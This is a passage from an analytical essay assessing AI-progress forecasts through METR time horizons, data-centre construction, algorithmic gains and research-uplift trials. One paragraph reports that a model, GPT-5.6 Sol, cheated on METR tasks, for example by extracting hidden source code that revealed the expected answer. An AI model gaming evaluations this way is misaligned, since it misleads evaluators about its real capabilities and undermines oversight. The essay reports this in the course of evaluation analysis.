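where $P(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at two hours and 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of short posts on LessWrong, gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Those two values imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8, and the same curve would put the 95% horizon at under four minutes. METR doesn't report horizons at very high success rates, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

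An AI with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on two-hour tasks on average, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's contractors start each task without knowing the project, so METR suggests reading "two hours" as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for an employee who already knows the work. The times for long tasks are the least certain. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* notes that contractors failed a task if they did not finish within eight hours. If a typical person needs ten hours and only the quickest finish in eight, the recorded time will be too short. For tasks with no reliable human times, METR uses estimates.

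### Why forecasters rely on it

Task-length measurements are attractive mainly because of their trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so anyone who specifies the horizon an automated coder needs can extend the line to get a predicted date.

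If the 80% horizon is four hours and an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 500-fold, which is about nine doublings. That takes three years if the horizon doubles every four months, and just over four years if it doubles every five and a half months. Raising the requirement to three working years adds six to nine months, depending on the doubling time.

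Forecasters have changed both of these assumptions. In April 2026 Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland shortened his to four and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Only part of that change came from new measurements, since the lower requirement was a judgement about what the measurements mean.

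The trend could also change pace. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error takes up a sizable share of companies' spending on computing power and that share can no longer grow as quickly.

### One set of results, two grades

In the February grade, the 80% time horizon scored 1.04 against a central run of the team's forecasting model at the scenario's speed, and 0.66 against the graph the team first published, which contained an error and rose faster.

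Both grades measure the same AIs. In the nine months from April to December 2025, the AIs progressed a little over nine months along the corrected curve, or about six months along the faulty one. If each pace continued, the scenario's superhuman coder would arrive in February 2027 based on the corrected curve and about a year later based on the faulty one.

Readers had been using the faulty graph in the meantime. In August 2025, a reply to tdo compared GPT-5's 25 minutes with a curve from *AI 2027* that showed four hours by the end of the year, and called the result strong evidence against the accelerating version of the forecast. The writer didn't expect any model to close the gap in 2025. That was a reasonable conclusion from the graph, but it was partly due to the graph's mistake.

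A pace is especially sensitive to the reference line early in a forecast. If models have reached half the predicted horizon, and the horizon should double every four months, they are four months late. That delay gives a pace of 0.56 nine months into the forecast, but 0.89 three years in. A factor of two in the horizon is small compared with the uncertainty of the measurements, but in February it could determine whether a forecast looked nearly right or twice too fast.

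Switching curves affects the overall grade less, because the time horizon is one indicator among several. With the four equal categories assumed earlier, and SWE-bench as the other half of the benchmark category, the switch changes the total by about five percentage points. If all fifteen predictions are averaged instead, the change is two or three points.

METR also revises its estimates. By April 2026, after METR had enlarged its task set and corrected a modelling mistake, Lee gave GPT-5's 50% horizon as three hours, up from two hours and 17 minutes. A grader therefore has to make sure the forecast and the result use the same version of the measure.

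### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it had too few. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task set as "nearly saturated". Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

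The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of five to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval spans 15 months of progress. METR's David Rein warned on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

Cheating made the problem worse. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. It detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Depending on how METR scored those runs, the model's 50% horizon could be anywhere from 11.3 hours, if cheating counted as failure, to more than 270 hours. That gap is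 about four and a half doublings, or 18 months of progress at the trend rate, and METR doesn't consider any of the estimates reliable.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that people worry too much about models outgrowing the tasks, because this has happened only at a 50% success rate. He says the tasks still leave plenty of room at 80%, and more at 95%. He is right about the 80% horizon, which was still only about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview when its 50% horizon had passed 16 hours. The AI Futures Project's grade uses the 80% horizon, so it is less affected by this problem, though cheating can distort either figure.

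METR has started to use other kinds of test. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it tested the model's capabilities with five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. On 20 November it published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

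The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at judgement than at coding. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are good evidence of a gap, but they can't yet show how fast it is closing, because a model could improve a great deal at designing tests before METR's staff found one useful.

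### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, had already argued against an imminent runaway in AI progress in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November, he turned to the time-horizon charts. He thinks they may be accurate about benchmark tasks but badly wrong about improving AI, the work that matters most to the forecast.

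Naam's evidence comes from two companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, gave monthly success rates from January to July for agents on research tasks of different lengths. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) extended the series to October and changed the method. Naam has no equivalent data for Anthropic, which has published less and made METR redact much of the evidence in its November assessment of the company.

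Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because some tasks were ambiguous or impossible and some of the agents' tools were faulty.

Naam uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to get a benchmark figure for the same models. Among the models METR has tested, a rise of about five points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Extrapolating this relationship gives a horizon of roughly nine hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's, and one of roughly six hours, 41 times as long as Google's. Naam says the *AI 2027* curve is too high by a factor of more than 100.

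He accepts that exponential growth would soon close even a gap that large, since a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at four months each. His argument therefore depends on his further claim that the gap is growing. He writes that OpenAI's real-world 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implies.

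Naam's data tests whether the time horizon is a good proxy for research work, and for that purpose it is far more direct than METR's. The comparison with *AI 2027* doesn't show that the scenario was wrong about time horizons, because *AI 2027* forecast performance on METR-style tasks and, as Naam acknowledges, warned that real work could be quite different. Naam describes the scenario's chart as predicting tasks of several months by now, whereas the team's 2025 model, run at the scenario's speed, reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026, which is still hundreds of times longer than 16 minutes.

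### Whether the two kinds of hour are comparable

METR measures how long tasks take contractors who don't know the code. OpenAI's figures are estimates of how long the work would take people, presumably ones who already know the company's code. Naam notes that an expert in the right field may be up to ten times faster than METR's generally skilled programmers. If so, a task that OpenAI rates at 16 minutes could take a contractor up to 160 minutes. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to about threefold, and Google's to about fourfold.

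The criteria for success also differ. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, and a computer scores them. OpenAI counts how often agents complete research tasks on their own. If a researcher has to clear up a misunderstanding halfway through, the task presumably doesn't count as a success, although the agent may have saved her most of an afternoon. But researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they may not delegate those that an agent would obviously fail, which would raise the success rate.

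METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than most paid work and doesn't deny that they are easier. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He bases this on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. For example, the tasks involve no other people or agents to coordinate with, and most don't penalise mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. His conclusion seems too strong, because a model that can complete long, tidy tasks has at least one of the abilities that long, untidy ones require. But the differences are good reasons not to treat METR's hours as hours of employment.

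A constant gap would only delay the forecast, so it matters a great deal whether Naam is right that the gap is growing.

### How fast real-work horizons are growing

OpenAI's success rates provide a rough check. From March to October, they rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The table below gives the results of fitting the kind of curve METR uses to each month's two rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

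| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row is an extrapolation to tasks much shorter than those in the data, so it deserves little confidence by itself, even though its October value happens to match Naam's. Comparing the rows is still informative. Progress at 80% looks very slow, as Naam says, but the 50% horizon doubles almost as fast as METR's.

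Over a similar period, since August 2025, OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). By Naam's five-point rule, this corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon every 3.7 months. Progress on real work therefore seems to have lagged behind progress on benchmarks at both success rates, but only slightly at 50%.

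Failures unrelated to task length may partly explain the difference. If a fifth of the tasks that researchers hand over were impossible, because the request made no sense or a tool was broken, no agent could exceed 80% success at any task length. If a tenth were impossible, a model with GPT-5's curve would lose about a quarter of its 50% horizon and more than half of its 80% horizon. Naam adjusts for such failures and finds that his conclusions hold, but an 80% horizon depends heavily on the size of that adjustment.

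The more relevant success rate depends on the use. A researcher who runs several agents and checks their work can benefit from agents that succeed half the time. A company that wants to do without human programmers needs much greater reliability, so Naam's 80% figure is the better guide to the automated coder.

### The changing mix of tasks

OpenAI warns that its success rates depend on which tasks researchers delegate as well as on how good the models are. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

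A change in the mix of tasks can hide progress. Suppose researchers give an agent equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, and it succeeds on 79% of the monitoring tasks and 25% of the serving-code tasks, or 52% overall. A better model succeeds on 85% and 40%. Researchers trust it more, so they make serving code four-fifths of its tasks. The overall success rate falls to 49%, although the new model is better at both kinds of work.

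The mix of tasks could also exaggerate progress if researchers learn which tasks agents do well and assign them only those. Grouping tasks by length doesn't solve this, because a three-hour monitoring task and a three-hour coding task may differ greatly in difficulty.

The mix of delegated tasks probably changed, since OpenAI's agents went from half a working day to 5.7 working days of activity per researcher per day. It is hard to say whether this raised or lowered the success rate. People who delegate eleven times as much are probably handing over work they used to keep for themselves, which would make the agents' progress look slower than it was. But they may also be starting many simple jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, which would make it look faster. OpenAI could settle much of this by giving each new model a fixed sample of old tasks, or by publishing success rates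 for each kind of work over time.

### Tasks that an AI can check for itself

Naam finds much shorter horizons on research work than on METR's tasks, but Ryan Greenblatt finds much longer ones on some software tasks. His *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026) covers programming projects that need few new ideas and have results that are cheap and easy to check, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. He estimates that the 50% horizon on these projects is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and thinks a factor well above 100 is plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about four.

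This is because an AI can write its own tests for such a project, then keep changing the program until it passes them. The AI can usually recover from bad decisions, because the tests reveal them and it can try again. Greenblatt tried this on two projects that he thought would take people three to 30 years of work. The AIs produced what looked like three to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor and he had to remind them to keep going.

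He also gave the AIs the research task of improving something that experts had already optimised. The AIs made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress. They were bad at finding promising ideas and at deciding how long to spend on each, and they wasted time waiting for experiments.

Greenblatt thinks that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are shorter than on METR's tasks, but only by a factor of two or three. In spring 2026 he saw no sign that the gap was growing quickly. That factor is close to what remains of Naam's gap after the tenfold allowance for expertise, though Greenblatt was mainly discussing 50% success and was writing before the data Naam uses. Greenblatt's estimates together imply that the same models have horizons at least 40 times as long on easily checked programming projects as on a typical company task. METR's figure falls between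 the two, and a different choice of tasks could have moved it far in either direction.

Little of today's AI research consists of easily checked projects. Some infrastructure and efficiency work comes close, but most experiments are expensive to run or need judgement to interpret. Greenblatt nevertheless raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. He had underestimated what the models could do, and he suspects that a lot of research progress comes from fairly routine work, so very fast AI engineers could speed up research considerably even with mediocre judgement.

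## Data-centre construction and capability

Benchmark scores and time horizons record something an AI did, but seven of the fifteen predictions in the February grade were about computing power, which companies buy before they have a model to test. AI Futures Project judged these predictions to be mostly on pace, although its best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5. Both can be true, because a company with five times as many chips doesn't have to train a model five times as large.

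### What the scenario predicted

Dean (2025) set out the figures behind the scenario in *Compute Forecast*. He counts chips in *H100-equivalents*, where one unit is the processing power of an Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Most of the outcomes below come from two Epoch AI publications. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates the world's stock of chips and OpenAI's share of it, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers OpenAI's spending.

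| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, in H100-equivalents | 18 million in 2025, 40 million in 2026 | About 20 million, in a 2026 estimate |
| World spending on AI data centres | $400 billion in 2025 | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year |
| World power for AI | 15 gigawatts in 2025 | Probably 17 gigawatts or more |
| Leading company's share of the world's chips | 9% around the end of 2025 | 10-15% (OpenAI) |
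| Leading company's spending on computing | $16 billion in 2025, $40 billion in 2026 | About $17 billion, then $50 billion committed |
| Largest training run, in operations | $10^{27}$ by May 2025, $4 \cdot 10^{27}$ by February 2026 | Probably no more than about $5 \cdot 10^{26}$ in 2025 |

Two of these outcomes are rough calculations. Colossus 2, a large data centre in Memphis, needs about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and at that rate 20 million would need 17 gigawatts. Older chips need more, and cooling adds to the total. The second calculation, for the largest training run, uses Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. If the chips achieved 35% of their maximum speed, as Dean assumes for this kind of training, they performed between $1 \cdot 10^{26}$ and $5 \cdot 10^{26}$ operations. The scenario's May 2025 model takes two to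 nine times as many operations to train.

The predictions about chips and money did well, and OpenAI had a larger share of the world's chips than Dean expected. The prediction about the largest training run appears to be a clear miss, though AI Futures Project was extremely uncertain about this. It couldn't rule out a larger run because companies say little about how much computing power their runs use.

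Even predictions about physical quantities can be ambiguous. Dean's table lists 29 gigawatts for the world's AI power in 2026, but AI Futures Project put 38 in the scenario. If the world had 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and reaches 29 at the end of 2026, it is exactly on pace by Dean's table. Its pace during 2026 is about 0.71 when measured against steady exponential growth from 15 to 38 gigawatts.

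### From a building site to working chips

Announcements are the easiest measure of data-centre construction to count and the least reliable. Elon Musk, whose company owns the Colossus 2 data centre, announced that the site had reached one gigawatt. Satellite images showed enough cooling for only 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site could power 239 megawatts of computing equipment in January 2026, 490 in April and 946 in June. The announcement was wrong, but apparently only months early.

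Epoch AI estimates these figures from equipment that is hard to hide from satellites. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the number and type of cooling units show roughly how much power a site can use. In September 2025, Colossus 2 had 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. In its stock-market listing documents, SpaceX described the site's first group of chips as about 110,000 processors using 210 megawatts, which is close to the satellite-based estimate and supports the method.

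Most sites have no such filing to check estimates against. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. In Dean's forecast, the world's AI power nearly doubles during 2026, so an error of that size equals about six months of growth. Errors at individual sites will partly cancel in a world total, unless the method is biased in the same direction at every site. Epoch AI also misses many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could use a significant amount of power.

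In November 2026 Epoch AI ranked Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle data centre first by current capacity, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 was still at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Abilene site was at 824, about as much as the city of San Diego uses on average. Given the margin of error, the true order could easily be different. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin ranks first by planned capacity, at 2,263 megawatts, which it should reach in 2028. A grader who mistook planned capacity for current capacity would more than double the current record.

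The number of chips at a site is uncertain even when its power is known. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* derives most of its chip counts from a site's power and the energy efficiency of the chips that companies buy most. A count derived from the power estimate can't confirm that estimate. If the chips arrive late and a hall is half empty, both the power estimate and the chip count will be too high.

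The type of chip also matters. By Dean's figures, a gigawatt can run 1 million H100s, or the equivalent of about 1.5 million with Nvidia's next generation of chips and 1.8 million with the one after. This is presumably why Colossus 2 is still the largest site by computing capacity in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026), although New Carlisle has more power.

Measured in chips, construction has kept up well with the scenario. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, equivalent to growth of 3.3 times a year. Dean expected the leading company's computing power to grow 3.4 times a year. The two rates are close, although Epoch AI's is for single sites rather than a whole company.

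### Who uses the chips, and for what

A data centre's owner often shares it with other companies. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use Colossus 2 alongside its owner. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Google and Meta own around a third of the total, but their AI labs may get only about half of that, because the companies also need chips for cloud customers and for recommending content. Construction worldwide could therefore keep pace with a forecast while the leading developer fell behind it, or the reverse.

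Developers divide their chips between research and serving customers. Dean forecast that in 2026 the leading company would use 40% of its computing power for training runs, 28% for serving customers, and most of the rest for generating training data and running experiments. By the end of 2027, if the company kept racing, experiments would use 35%, training runs 20% and serving customers 13%.

Outsiders rarely see how AI companies divide their spending on research computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of it went to final training runs, the ones that produced released models, at three companies. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The latter two are much smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending when they went public.

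Dean's breakdown for 2024 implies about 60%. Much of the difference may come from definitions, since he includes attempts at training large models that may never be released. Denain and Wu also measured spending rather than operations, and the final runs' share of operations was probably higher because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Even so, the gap is large enough to make Dean's method look unreliable for predicting the size of a run.

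When the final training run uses a small share of a company's computing, the total number of chips is a poor guide to the run's size. A company that uses a tenth of its research computing for the final run could triple that run without buying more chips, by cutting its other research by 22%. It could also double its chips and make the run smaller.

### A smaller run and a better model

OpenAI seems to have done the second of these with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less computing power than GPT-4.5's. Over the same period, OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion a year to $9 billion. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ operations if it had followed the pattern of earlier GPT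 models. *AI 2027* predicted that amount for the leading company's model of May 2025.

OpenAI could use a smaller run because training methods had changed. Developers first *pre-train* a model to predict huge amounts of text, then *post-train* it on particular skills. Until 2024, pre-training typically took about 100 times as much computing power as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found much better ways to post-train models to reason through problems. Epoch AI estimates that with these techniques, a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old kind.

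OpenAI could in principle have applied the new method to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more experiments and training data than the company had time for, with Anthropic's models already ahead at coding.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, the best models were often not the largest, and GPT-5 was an extreme case. Most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or 56-fold over the period. A grader who used the largest run to measure capability would therefore have marked AI down for a technique that made models better.

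Epoch AI didn't expect the reduction in training compute to last, and predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI's next flagship model would probably use more than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, companies were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months, which would close a hundredfold gap in eight months. Further increases would then make the whole training run larger.

The size of the largest data centre doesn't limit the size of the largest training run. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that no single cluster had enough computing power for that model, so the company had to train it across several. A large site also doesn't have to be used for a large run. If all the chips at Colossus 2 in June 2026 had worked on one model for four months, at 35% of their maximum speed, they would have performed about $4 \cdot 10^{27}$ operations, which is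 what *AI 2027* predicted for the run ending in February 2026. With a tenth of the chips, the run would have been about the size of GPT-4.5's, and satellite images of the site would have looked the same.

### Better algorithms

By the scenario's estimate, about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms, so a grader who knew the exact size of every training run would still miss that half.

For example, suppose training compute grows five times a year. In one world, better algorithms also triple what researchers get from each operation every year. In another, they multiply it by six. After two years, effective compute has grown by

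$$5^2 \times 3^2 = 225 \quad \text{or} \quad 5^2 \times 6^2 = 900$$

Companies in both worlds have built identical data centres and done training runs of identical size, but the second world is four times further ahead. The first world needs about six more months to catch up, so its pace is 0.8 of the second's. A grade based on construction would be the same for both.

Satellite images can show data-centre construction, but not algorithmic progress. Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by comparing how much computing power older and newer methods need to reach the same result, so the estimate depends on which result they choose. The method also assumes that training compute is a meaningful single quantity. If a company uses a large model to write training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's training compute should include the large model's. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines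 Update* calls it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as one number that determines capability. The forecasters' website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index by default instead of effective compute.

### Two forecasts scored on their inputs

A forecaster can predict spending and data-centre construction well and still go badly wrong, as Ajeya Cotra did in her 2020 forecast, which put AGI in the 2050s. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's grading on LessWrong quoted Scott Alexander's retrospective on the forecast. Alexander judged that Cotra had been close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy, and had more or less predicted the data-centre boom. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while the later estimate was 200%.

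Over five years, algorithmic efficiency grows 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200% a year. A grader in 2025 who checked only spending and chip prices would have found the forecast on schedule, even though effective compute was about 65 times what the forecast implied.

Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of AlexNet, an early image-recognition system. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and hard ones. AlexNet was an easy task by then. Cotra had said that she was least sure of this part of her forecast, and that she had rounded the rate down where others might round it up. Alexander also mentions smaller errors that happened to be in the same direction, such as the simplifying assumption that companies would not train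 models for longer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much more aggressive forecast in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow about 3.2-fold a year, so effective compute would grow about tenfold a year. He thought AI might well be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

In June 2025, Nathan Delisle checked the growth rates in Aschenbrenner's essay and found them roughly right, though individual models were up to a factor of three above or below the trend. When growth is tenfold a year, a factor of three is about six months of progress. In March 2026, Jamie Harris found that models had reached the benchmark scores Aschenbrenner expected, but that the shocking leap in ability he described hadn't really arrived. Harris put AI revenue at $60 billion at most, compared with about $100 billion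 in the essay.

A scorecard from mid-2026 rated investment ahead of Aschenbrenner's forecast and effective compute on track, though it took the compute rating from Delisle. It left the prediction about AI researchers open because nobody had shown an AI doing research from start to finish on its own. It marked as wrong his prediction that freely available models would fade as leading companies kept their algorithms secret, since the best of these models were only three to six months behind.

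Stock Alarm (2026), a blog for investors, published the most generous audit. It gave Aschenbrenner full credit for predicting a one-gigawatt cluster by 2026, based on several sites that companies had announced or were already running. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had less than half a gigawatt in April. New Carlisle has since passed one gigawatt, but a site of that size fulfils the prediction only if a company can use it as a single training cluster. Epoch AI warns that companies can divide a data centre among many users and jobs.

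The audits found that Aschenbrenner's inputs were about right or too low. They had much less evidence on whether AI could do a researcher's job, which the inputs were supposed to predict.

### What construction is good evidence for

Data-centre construction is most informative when it falls short of what a forecast requires. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, if current trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will need 1,000 times the computing power of today's, along with gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars. Nobody can assemble these resources quickly or secretly. If companies stopped breaking ground on new sites, forecasters would know well before any benchmark showed a slowdown.

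Suppose a reader thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. She expects construction to stay on schedule in 95% of cases where progress is fast, because fast progress needs the chips, and in 60% of cases where it is slow, because investors may build too much. If construction stays on schedule, her probability of fast progress rises from 50% to 61%. If it falls behind, her probability drops to 11%. These numbers are made up, but whenever chips are necessary for fast progress and don't guarantee it, a delay should shift her forecast more than staying on schedule does. A good score on construction should therefore move a forecast only slightly.

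GPT-5 weakens the argument somewhat, since better methods made up for a smaller run. But OpenAI learned how to use those methods through experiments, which also need chips. Dean expects a shortage of computing power for experiments to limit research more as AIs take over more of the labour, because a company with plenty of AI researchers will not have enough to test all their ideas. If he is right, a company's total computing power for research is a better indicator than the size of its largest run. It is also somewhat easier to estimate, from the company's spending and the sites it is known to use.

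Outsiders can check data-centre construction in a way they can't check most claims about AI. Musk exaggerated the capacity of Colossus 2 in an announcement, and anyone with a satellite image could check his claim by counting the site's chillers. Outsiders have no equivalent way to check how much of a benchmark score comes from training on similar tasks.

AI Futures Project's own projection already allows for a slowdown. If events continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expects training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly than they have so far, so its adjusted period runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

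## Research speed-up and revenue as more direct measures

The length of task that an AI can finish alone matters to *AI 2027* mainly because longer tasks should lead to faster research. Newman called this speed-up, or uplift, the most important part of the forecast, and AI Futures Project now gives coding uplift more weight than time horizons or revenue when it predicts the automated coder. Uplift is very hard to measure, and published figures since early 2025 range from 0.84, meaning that AI slowed programmers down, to 12.

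### From faster coding to faster progress

Some of that spread arises because some people measure the speed-up in coding, others in AI research, and others in AI progress as a whole. The speed-up is smaller for research than for coding because a shortage of chips delays experiments, and smaller still for overall progress because part of that comes from larger training runs.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, puts rough numbers on this chain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If AI makes labour $L$ times as fast and computing power stays the same, research on algorithms speeds up by a factor of

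$$a = \sqrt{L}$$

Doubling the speed of labour gives a speed-up of 1.41. This is slightly more than the 1.33 for a group that spends half its time waiting, because researchers in Cotra's model can partly make up for scarce chips, for example by designing smaller experiments. If algorithms and computing power each supply half of all progress, as the scenario assumes, overall progress speeds up by a factor of $(1 + a)/2$.

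Each row of the table below starts from one published figure and calculates the other two.

| Starting figure | Researchers' labour | AI research uplift | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's second trial, highest result | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Kokotajlo's coding estimate, August 2026 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| *AI 2027*, end of 2026 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.45 |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
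| AI's part of METR's estimate, October 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The first two rows are generous because they treat a gain in coding as a gain in everything a researcher does. Even so, Kokotajlo's estimate supports a speed-up in overall progress of only 1.2, about the lowest value METR considers plausible for Anthropic. Either coding uplift at Anthropic was much higher than 2, METR's central estimate is too high, or a shortage of chips holds research back less than the model assumes.

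### Trials with programmers

METR ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. METR reported that tasks took 19% longer when developers used AI. The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and experts had predicted savings of 38-39%.

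Even after the trial, the developers believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast, but they had worked at 0.84 times their usual speed. The trial is a poor guide to today's tools, but it is still a good reason to distrust programmers' estimates of their own speed-up.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the trial's results are unreliable. Many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably affected who joined. AI Futures Project gives the measured uplift as 1.04 to 1.2, and METR thinks the true figure was higher.

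Some developers who did take part left out tasks they expected AI to speed up, as METR notes in its progress report. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. With AI she finishes in 7.5 hours instead of ten, an uplift of 1.33. If she leaves four of the five faster tasks out of the trial, the remaining six take 5.5 hours instead of six, and METR measures an uplift of 1.09.

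The trial can also understate the speed-up for developers who run several agents at once. Someone who completes three tasks side by side in three hours may record three hours for each. If each would have taken her three hours by hand, the trial shows no gain, though she has done three times as much work in the same time.

Both problems get worse as AI improves, so this kind of trial works best when AI isn't very useful. METR has looked for alternatives, including an analysis of 5,305 transcripts of its staff's sessions with Claude Code (*Notes*, 2026). A transcript shows what the AI did, but not whether the person would otherwise have done it by hand, so the method can only give an upper limit on the time saved.

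### What Anthropic's staff report

Asking people to estimate their own speed-up is much easier than running a trial. Around the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic surveyed 30 of its heaviest Claude Code users, and their median estimate was 1.25. In April 2026, the average estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was 4. The gain above 1 therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, about three and a half doublings in seven months.

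That is a doubling every two months. AI Futures Project lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend for Anthropic's models. Kokotajlo uses five months in his forecast, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt think growth has been slower.

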